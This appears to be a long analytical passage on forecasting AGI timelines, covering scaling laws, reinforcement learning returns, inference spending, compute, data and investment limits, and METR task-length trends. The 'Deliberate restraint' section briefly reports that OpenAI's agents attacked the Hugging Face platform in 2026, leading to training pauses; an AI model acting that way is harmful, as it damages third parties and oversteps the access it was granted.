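The scaling position depends on lower loss bringing new abilities, since customers have no use for lower loss itself. Pachocki gives examples from the history of OpenAI's models. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs fairly consistently. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of reasoning in written steps. The advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came after the loss fell below 0.8. But Pachocki stresses that nobody could predict which ability would appear at which loss, and he says he doesn't know what the next ones will be.

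Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether some abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. That year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero or near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

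Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps usually come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits and a model gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 90% per digit, the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but scores on a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer stay near zero and then jump. When the three researchers switched to measures that give partial credit, many of the jumps became gradual improvements.

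This explains the graphs convincingly, but it is less reassuring about practical use, where people often need the whole answer to be right. A single false step invalidates a proof. If a proof has 200 steps, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time will complete 13% of its attempts, and one that gets each right 99.9% of the time will complete 82%. Real systems check their work and go back, which makes the difference less stark. Still, OpenAI's mathematicians could well have seen a sudden large increase in results from a model that had improved gradually.

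To predict when a model will manage a certain job, forecasters would need to know how reliable it must be at each step and how that reliability depends on the loss. They can estimate both for a short test with many past results, but neither for running a laboratory or a small business. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted where different abilities would fall on OpenAI's scale.

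OpenAI doesn't know the value of E for its dataset, but progress on the loss will slow as models approach it. Pachocki says that smaller gains will then correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. That could be true, since the last predictable details of a program are presumably the hardest to work out. But the claim deserves some suspicion, because a slowdown in the curve would look the same whether models were nearing a profound understanding of code or pretraining had stopped helping.

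### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

When a developer uses RL on answers that software can check, the model might make 16 attempts at one problem and get four right. If right attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. The developer repeats this across a large collection of problems.

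If all 16 attempts fail, every attempt scores exactly the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will get at least one success in fewer than 2% of groups of that size. This is why RL needs a good pretrained model to start from, and why it became so productive only after pretraining had made models competent.

The returns from reinforcement learning (RL) have a different shape from those of pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to measure that shape. They plotted the share of problems a model solved against RL compute on a logarithmic scale and got an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, climbs, and levels off at a ceiling. Their formula has one constant for the ceiling, one for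 the steepness, and one for the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. If the steepness is 1, ten times that midpoint compute gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%, so the second tenfold increase adds only about 8% of the possible gain.

The team fitted the curve to the early part of a run and forecast the rest fairly accurately, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Some changes to the training method only made performance rise faster, while others raised its ceiling, as did starting from a larger model. The ceiling therefore depends on the model, the method and the set of problems, so the paper doesn't establish a limit for RL in general. It does suggest that adding compute to an unchanged training setup eventually brings little further improvement.

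Ord thinks the amount of compute RL needs is the bigger problem. He compared two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. One showed accuracy rising with RL compute, and the other with the amount of reasoning per question. By his reading, the RL slope was about half as steep, so an improvement that took 100 times more reasoning would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. He also argues that RL gives the model very little information for the compute it uses, because the model may write tens of thousands of tokens and get back a single pass or fail, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction at every token.

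Developers could accept this at first because RL was a tiny part of the training bill. Multiplying a tiny cost by a thousand may leave the total almost unchanged, but once RL costs as much as pretraining, each further tenfold increase in RL multiplies the whole bill several times. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that RL was fast catching up with pretraining in scale, and that once it had, the total effect would be a one-time gain of less than a year of progress.

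Later results don't quite fit that prediction. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, looks at how quickly each company's best models have risen on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company then kept to its new rate fairly steadily. If RL had given only a one-time boost, progress should have slowed back towards its old rate, which may still happen. For OpenAI, the recovery in pretraining in 2026 could also have offset fading gains from RL.

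Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* can't show which change contributed most to the acceleration it reports, because heavier use of RL, longer reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within the same few months. One of its four measures, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at submitting working code there and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't concentrated on such conditions. If so, RL improves what developers train for much more than it improves ability in general, which weakens forecasts that extend the faster trend to AGI.

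### Whether RL adds abilities

A more basic dispute is whether RL only brings out abilities that the pretrained model already has. Pachocki leans toward this view, describing pretraining as creating the AI and the later methods as ways to elicit its latent capabilities. Raschka similarly writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge and that later training lets the model access it.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues gave pretrained models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often solved more problems when both had large numbers of attempts. RL apparently made the models quicker to find solutions already within their reach,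 but also made them explore less.

Researchers at Nvidia reached a different conclusion the same year in *ProRL*. They trained a small model with RL for much longer and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the original model failed however many attempts it was given, while the trained one succeeded. Both results can be right, because short training on familiar mathematics mostly sharpens existing skills, while long training on tasks that are mostly new to the original model can build new ones.

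Counting any success in hundreds of attempts also sets a generous standard for the original model. A model with a 2% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 256 tries more than 99% of the time, but it is of no use to an employer who can't tell which attempts are right. Under definitions of AGI based on what a system can do, raising that chance from 2% to 90% counts as a new ability, even if the original model could already succeed occasionally.

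If RL mainly brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining, OpenAI's loss curve is the better guide to future progress, and a stall in pretraining would eventually stall everything else. If long RL runs build new skills, developers have a second source of progress that the curve doesn't measure. Kaplan replied to Pachocki that loss doesn't depend on the RL stage.

### Longer reasoning at the time of use

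A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. If it has to give the answer at once, a hard problem gets no more calculation than an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps allows more calculation, because each step goes through the whole network again and the model can build on what it has already written. Companies use reinforcement learning to train models to use these steps well, by trying an approach, checking it and starting again if it fails. Companies can also run many attempts in parallel and pick the most common answer.

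Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each tenfold increase adds a similar number of percentage points until the score nears its ceiling. OpenAI's charts for its o1 model showed this pattern on a mathematics competition. In December 2024, a later OpenAI model, o3, was tested on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. It scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, a gain of about five points for every tenfold increase.

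Pachocki says a weakness of his measure is that written reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity, which is calculated from the loss. A company pays for a training run once and spreads the cost over everyone who uses the model, but it pays for longer reasoning on every question.

Ord argues that this makes recent progress look better than it is. If each new record depends on spending more per task, then a chart of records reflects both real improvement and higher spending. He calculates that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as a person. By contrast, Epoch AI found in a 2025 analysis that the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

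Both findings can be true, because Ord looks at the newest achievement and Epoch AI at an old one. If a task costs $1,000 when a model first manages it and the price then falls tenfold each year, the task costs $10 two years later. By then, the newest achievement may again cost $1,000 or more. The high cost of new achievements would then delay the use of AGI but not its first appearance, unless that first appearance cost more than any company could spend.

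People still disagree about how much of the recent progress came from spending more per task. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite side from Ord, and a comment on it proposes comparing how fast the cost of running the models doubles with how fast the length of the tasks they can complete doubles. If cost grows faster, each hour of work is getting more expensive and the trend can't continue for long, but if cost grows more slowly, each hour of work is getting cheaper even as the models improve. This comparison is a better test than the price of any single record result, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them.

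### The step from these regularities to AGI

Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the inputs that are useful for prediction, because they "have shown empirical regularity", though their report endorses no particular forecast. That seems about right, since a developer with more compute and data can expect its next pretrained model to predict text better, and can estimate by how much. It can also expect RL to raise the success rate on checkable problems until the gains level off, and it can gain some accuracy by letting the model reason longer.

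These methods lead to AGI only if every ability in the chosen definition improves with at least one of them and reaches the human level before the money, chips or data run out. This is most plausible for work that software can check quickly, and harder to defend for a month-long project with no agreed measure of success. An RL system would have to wait a month for one doubtful score, when the same compute could have produced thousands of clear ones on short problems. Developers can break long projects into short, checkable pieces, but someone has to know what the right pieces are.

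The best argument for the premise is the record of past models. Nobody designed GPT-3 to learn from examples in its prompt, but the ability appeared when OpenAI trained a larger model. Critics have often claimed that language models would never do a particular task shortly before a new model did it. After several such cases, it is reasonable to expect more, even without knowing how they will come about.

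Continual learning is a difficult case for that argument. Loss measures how well a model with fixed weights predicts text, so a model could in principle reach the lowest possible loss and still keep nothing from one session to the next. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, despite all the RL in between. OpenAI's loss barely improved in those years, so this doesn't show that better pretraining can't help. GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test because it came after the sharp fall in loss in 2026, but what it learned while playing ARC-AGI-3 still disappeared when the run ended. Lower loss might help indirectly, by making models so good at writing and using notes that fixed weights matter little in practice. Making the weights change during use would take a different training method, however much compute a developer had.

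## Whether compute, data and money can keep growing until 2036

A forecast made in late 2026 that AGI is five to ten years away puts its arrival between 2031 and 2036. The scaling position holds only if developers can keep adding compute and data for much of that time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them about 3.5-fold. Ten more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by nearly 10 million.

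If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, developers would run out of money well before 2036. Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, cites Amodei's projection that a leading model of about 2028 would cost $10 billion to train, which several technology companies could pay from one year's profits. At that growth rate, the equivalent model of 2032 would cost $1.5 trillion. Growth therefore has to slow at some point, and forecasts depend on when it does and how much growth is left afterwards.

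### Training runs and chips

Even the present growth rate is uncertain, because the leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but that GPT-5 broke this pattern. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that by February 2026 no company had done a run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was already a year old, but they were very unsure. Todd says pretraining slowed because developers had found better uses for the money. He adds that a much larger pretraining run is the leading explanation for the strength of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the pause may be over.

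Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that the length of runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and expects it to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Rather than train for longer than that, a developer does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless companies made up the difference with more chips.

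The supply of chips is growing more slowly than that. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit.

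OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than the world's chip supply because the company has taken a larger share of that supply. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled that year. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and these growth rates continued, they would have about 80% within five years, and could then grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

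To increase that supply fourfold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, because a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much AI computing power each year as it did the year before. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

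### Electricity and construction

AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. One gigawatt could supply roughly a million US homes. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth will slow from threefold a year to 2.5-fold.

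Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so most of the largest sites of 2028 must already be under construction or close to it. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit. Epoch AI reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would reach about 6 million H100s by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by then. Unless another company builds a larger site, the record will fall behind its trend, although developers can also spread a training run across several sites.

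Construction delays are already affecting companies' spending plans. Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Such delays push growth back by months, but they are only weak evidence of a lasting electricity shortage.

### Capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720–740 billion. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If that estimate covers the same four companies, it is about 60% more than their planned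 spending for 2026.

Alphabet, Meta and Amazon can no longer pay for all their investment from their own income. Together they had $36.4 billion left after running costs and investment in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to *Financial Times* figures reported in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Together with Microsoft and Oracle, they sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

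Spending looks unlikely to stop suddenly in 2027, since Alphabet alone has over $1 trillion in purchase commitments, leases and other obligations. But Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*. Spending after that depends mostly on revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and lenders would be much more patient if a few companies grew like that.

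### How long the text will last

Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers will run out of it between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation gives a similar date. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 54 times the compute used to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer would reach that level in early 2028. Companies that train smaller models on more text will run out sooner.

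Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* gives a formula for what the repetition is worth:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. R\*, which the paper estimates at about 15.4, determines how quickly repetition loses its value. Four passes through the text are almost as useful as four times as much fresh text (3.7 times). Sixteen passes are worth only 10.6 times as much as one, and further repetition can't raise this above 16.4. Because the best amount of text grows with the square root of compute, four passes allow about 14 times as much compute, or another year and eight months of fivefold annual growth.

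Synthetic data, text that a model produces for training, could last much longer. For example, a developer can ask a model to solve 100,000 mathematics problems, use software to discard the wrong answers, and train the next model on the rest. Todd argues that this largely removes the data limit. The remaining solutions are correct and include all the reasoning, whereas people often leave most of it out when they publish an answer.

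How well the process works depends on the filter. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that when each model is trained on the unfiltered output of the one before, rare patterns disappear and quality eventually collapses. Another model can grade business plans or history essays, but less reliably than software can check a proof. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop progress in mathematics or programming before a shortage of money does. Running out of new human text is a more serious problem in subjects where good answers are hard to recognise.

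### Three estimates of efficiency

Better training methods have an effect similar to buying more chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency. If a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of the compute, a developer with the same chips has three times the effective compute. Published estimates of the gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things.

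The estimate of about 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho and colleagues (2024) calculated how quickly the compute that language models need to reach a fixed error on standard texts had fallen since 2012. The estimate mainly captures improvements in pretraining.

Some of the same researchers later combined many tests into one scale and measured how much the training compute needed for a fixed score had fallen. Genewein and colleagues report the result as about 6. Test scores can also reflect better RL and training data, which may explain the higher figure. But test scores depend more on which tests the researchers include.

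Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves 16- to 60-fold each year. He looked at how little compute later models needed to match a level that another model had already reached. Developers who are catching up have an advantage, since they can train on the leader's answers and already know that the goal is possible. His estimate is useful for predicting how soon a capability will become widespread, but it would greatly exaggerate progress at the frontier.

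### Ten years of effective compute

If physical compute grows 4 to 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 12 to 15 times a year, or roughly 5.5 to 6 factors of ten over five years. Genewein and colleagues use a slightly more cautious figure of 10 times a year, which gives five factors of ten over the same period.

If companies stopped increasing their spending, chips would still improve about 1.5-fold a year. Efficiency gains might fall to 2-fold a year because fewer new researchers would join and compute for experiments would grow more slowly. Effective compute would then triple each year, adding only about 2.4 factors of ten in the next five years.

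| Case | Physical compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Factors of ten in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth, lower figure | 4× | 3× | 5.4 |
| Recent growth, higher figure | 5× | 3× | 5.9 |
| Spending flat, efficiency slows | 1.5× | 2× | 2.4 |
| Spending flat, efficiency slows more | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.8 |
| Spending flat, efficiency unaffected | 1.5× | 3× | 3.3 |
| Spending up a third each year, efficiency unaffected | 2× | 3× | 3.9 |

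This difference is the basis of a well-known argument that AGI will either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in 2024 in the *From GPT-4 to AGI* section of *Situational Awareness*, under a heading that ended "It's this decade or bust". He measured progress in tenfold increases in effective compute and thought these were happening unusually fast. Some of the causes, such as the huge increase in spending, can't be repeated. Todd reaches a similar conclusion from the limits on money and the number of researchers, saying that we'll probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly.

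To illustrate the argument, suppose a forecaster doesn't know how much effective compute AGI needs, and gives each further tenfold increase an 8% chance of being the one that reaches it. If there are 5.4 such increases in the first five years, the chance of AGI by late 2031 is 43%. Another 2.4 in the next five years add 19 percentage points. The yearly chance falls from about 9% to 4%, but the later period still adds substantially to the total. Todd puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%, though he describes the case for AGI by 2030 only as serious.

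### How well the argument holds up

The calculation treats physical compute and efficiency as independent, but efficiency may slow when compute does. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and some improvements help only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) could explain only a small part of past efficiency gains with experiments on small models. They traced most of the rest to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. This dependence on compute strengthens the argument, because the five years after a slowdown might add 1.8 factors of ten instead of 2.4. AI systems that find efficiency gains themselves would have the opposite effect.

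Investment may also slow less than the argument assumes. If spending grew by a third each year and efficiency gains continued, the later period would add 3.9 factors, and the forecaster's 19% would rise to 31%. Even flat spending wouldn't abruptly stop compute growth, since companies would keep adding new chips to the ones they have. If the world's stock of AI compute had just tripled in a year, and companies then spent the same amount each year on chips that gave 50% more compute per dollar annually and retired none, the stock would double in the first year and grow 14-fold in five. Epoch AI similarly sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029.

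A bigger problem is that the argument measures progress only in effective compute. If AGI requires a new way of learning, its date depends on when someone finds one, and 2033 may be as likely as 2029. More compute probably helps the search by allowing more experiments, but nobody knows by how much. Even after years of slow growth, a researcher who succeeded in 2034 would have far more computing power than today. A slowdown around 2030 would therefore be a modest setback for the new-architecture position, but it would remove the main source of progress that the scaling position relies on.

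Some people expect the slowdown much sooner. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Todd agrees with part of Ord's reasoning, because RL now takes most of the training compute and so can grow only as fast as the total. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect slower growth in training compute and research staff. In their model, the period between full automation of coding and superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 without this slowdown, and from mid-2028 to mid-2030 with it. A slowdown that pushes back a near-term forecast by less than a year could push back a forecast for 2035 by much more, because its effects have longer to add up.

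### Deliberate restraint

Developers or governments could also decide to slow down. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its RL training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned RL run until the 28th (*Path to Astra*). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

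So far these pauses have had little effect on the trend. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz described as the latest frontier model. If effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, two weeks without any growth would leave it about 9% lower than it would otherwise have been. Developers can keep building data centres while training is paused, so they may make up even that loss.

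A lasting agreement would matter much more. In September, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies and countries to coordinate the pace of development, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei later proposed legislation. Sam Altman agreed with the general aim, while President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The effect of a limit would depend on what it restricts. If governments froze the physical compute of training runs but efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would still grow by 2.4 factors of ten in five years. OpenAI has suggested using its pretraining loss to help pace development, and a limit based on loss would restrict gains from better methods as well as from more chips.

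Many forecasts assume that development continues without deliberate restraint. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2031 if nobody intervenes and a 20% chance if governments impose a serious slowdown, which the forecaster considers 30% likely. The overall forecast is then 41%. The forecaster could consistently publish either 50% or 41%, but a reader who didn't know that the 50% assumes no intervention might think the forecaster had changed their mind. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters state how their dates would change under different investment and diplomatic scenarios, which would also show policymakers what difference a decision might make.

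## Forecasting from the length of tasks AI can complete

Some forecasters measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend, instead of starting from compute, data and money. METR publishes the best-known trend of this kind, which tracks the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the *AI 2027* team as calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, but he thinks it provides almost no evidence about whether such systems are coming.

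### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which software can score. Of these, 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour problems in research engineering. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to write code for a graphics chip that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

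The researchers then timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, it counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

Each AI agent attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Because agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, the researchers fitted a falling curve to each agent's results:

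p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success and *t* is the length of the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The researchers choose *h* and β to fit the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* = σ(0) = 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A hypothetical agent with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 would have an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task, a 50% chance for a one-hour task and a 23% chance for a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were between a sixth and a quarter as long as their 50% horizons.

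A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

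A 50% chance of success is also an average across tasks of similar length, and results vary a lot from task to task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The series so far

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The table combines its results with an earlier figure for GPT-2 and later ones for two Anthropic models.

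| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
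| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its earlier measurements. The Mythos figures come from *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a report by The Decoder.

Progress in early 2026 surprised even people close to the project. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Cotra looks back at her January forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would stay below about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks.

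Mythos Preview was still the newest model on METR's chart at the start of September. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

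### Why the doubling times differ

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against model release date and calculates the horizon's doubling time from the slope. That estimate depends on the start date of the fit and on which tasks the models attempt.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4× | 2019 to early 2025, original tasks |
| 196 days | 3.6× | 2019 to late 2025, original or expanded tasks |
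| 165 days | 4.6× | 2023 to late 2025, original tasks |
| 131 days | 6.9× | 2023 to late 2025, expanded tasks |
| 109 days | 10× | 2024 to late 2025, original tasks |
| 89 days | 17× | 2024 to late 2025, expanded tasks |

The expanded suite made recent progress look faster because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. METR's figures for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its figure for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. METR prefers the expanded suite, but the change of tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 by about a fifth.

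About four months is the most reasonable estimate of the recent doubling time. The seven-month estimate depends on three old models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which nobody used as agents in the modern sense. The 89-day estimate is based on less than two years of releases. Poleg reports that METR's fit, with data up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, so the impressive models of early 2026 hardly changed the result.

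It is much less clear whether the four-month doubling time will hold, because the rapid growth in training compute that accompanied METR's trend will probably slow. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach an infinite horizon on a definite date, but a good fit to past data can't rule out a future slowdown.

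### From a doubling time to a date

A forecaster extrapolates by dividing the target task length by the present horizon and counting the doublings needed to reach that ratio. A working month is 167 hours, or 13.9 times the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6. Since 2^3.8 is about 13.9, reaching a month takes 3.8 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4, and ten working years take 10.7. The dates in the table count from February 2026.

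| Target length | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | January 2027 | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |
| Working year | late 2027 | summer 2028 | mid-2030 |
| Ten working years | autumn 2028 | late summer 2029 | spring 2032 |

Two forecasters who both treat a one-year horizon as AGI could therefore disagree by almost two years only because one assumes the horizon doubles every four months and the other assumes every seven. The first would hold the imminent position, and the second would be close to the early end of the scaling position.

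However, the choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time can't explain forecasts of much later dates. Even with a doubling every seven months, the horizon would pass 500,000 hours, or more than 250 years of one person's work, in early 2035. A forecaster with a median of 2035 must expect the trend to slow down or think that AGI requires something the horizon doesn't measure.

METR's data doesn't determine how long a task AI must be able to complete to count as AGI, so forecasters have to assume a length. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to predict that AI would automate many month-long software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but this was not a prediction of AGI. A month might be enough if a company can break its work into month-long pieces. Someone who thinks AGI should be able to carry a research programme from a vague idea to a finished result could reasonably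 set the target at several years. Moving the target from a month to a year delays the forecast by 14 months at the faster of the two rates and 25 at the slower. Either delay is larger than the effect of the choice of rate on the one-month forecast.

Other definitions of AGI barely involve task length. A system could fail Legg's test for minimal AGI on a task that takes a person five minutes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little information about AGI beyond evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

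The starting point is uncertain too. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or over a year of progress if each doubling takes four months. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach about 32 hours by early December 2026 if it doubles every seven months, 67 hours if it doubles every four, and 127 hours if it doubles every 89 days. A good test could distinguish these predictions, but METR's January suite was unreliable above 16 hours.

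### A second trend, from many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses results from many tests, rather than human working time, to estimate together how capable each model is and how difficult each test is. A model scores highly if it does well on tests that most other models fail. Because enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch AI can place GPT-4 and the models of 2026 on one scale, even though a test that was hard for GPT-4 would be trivial for the later models.

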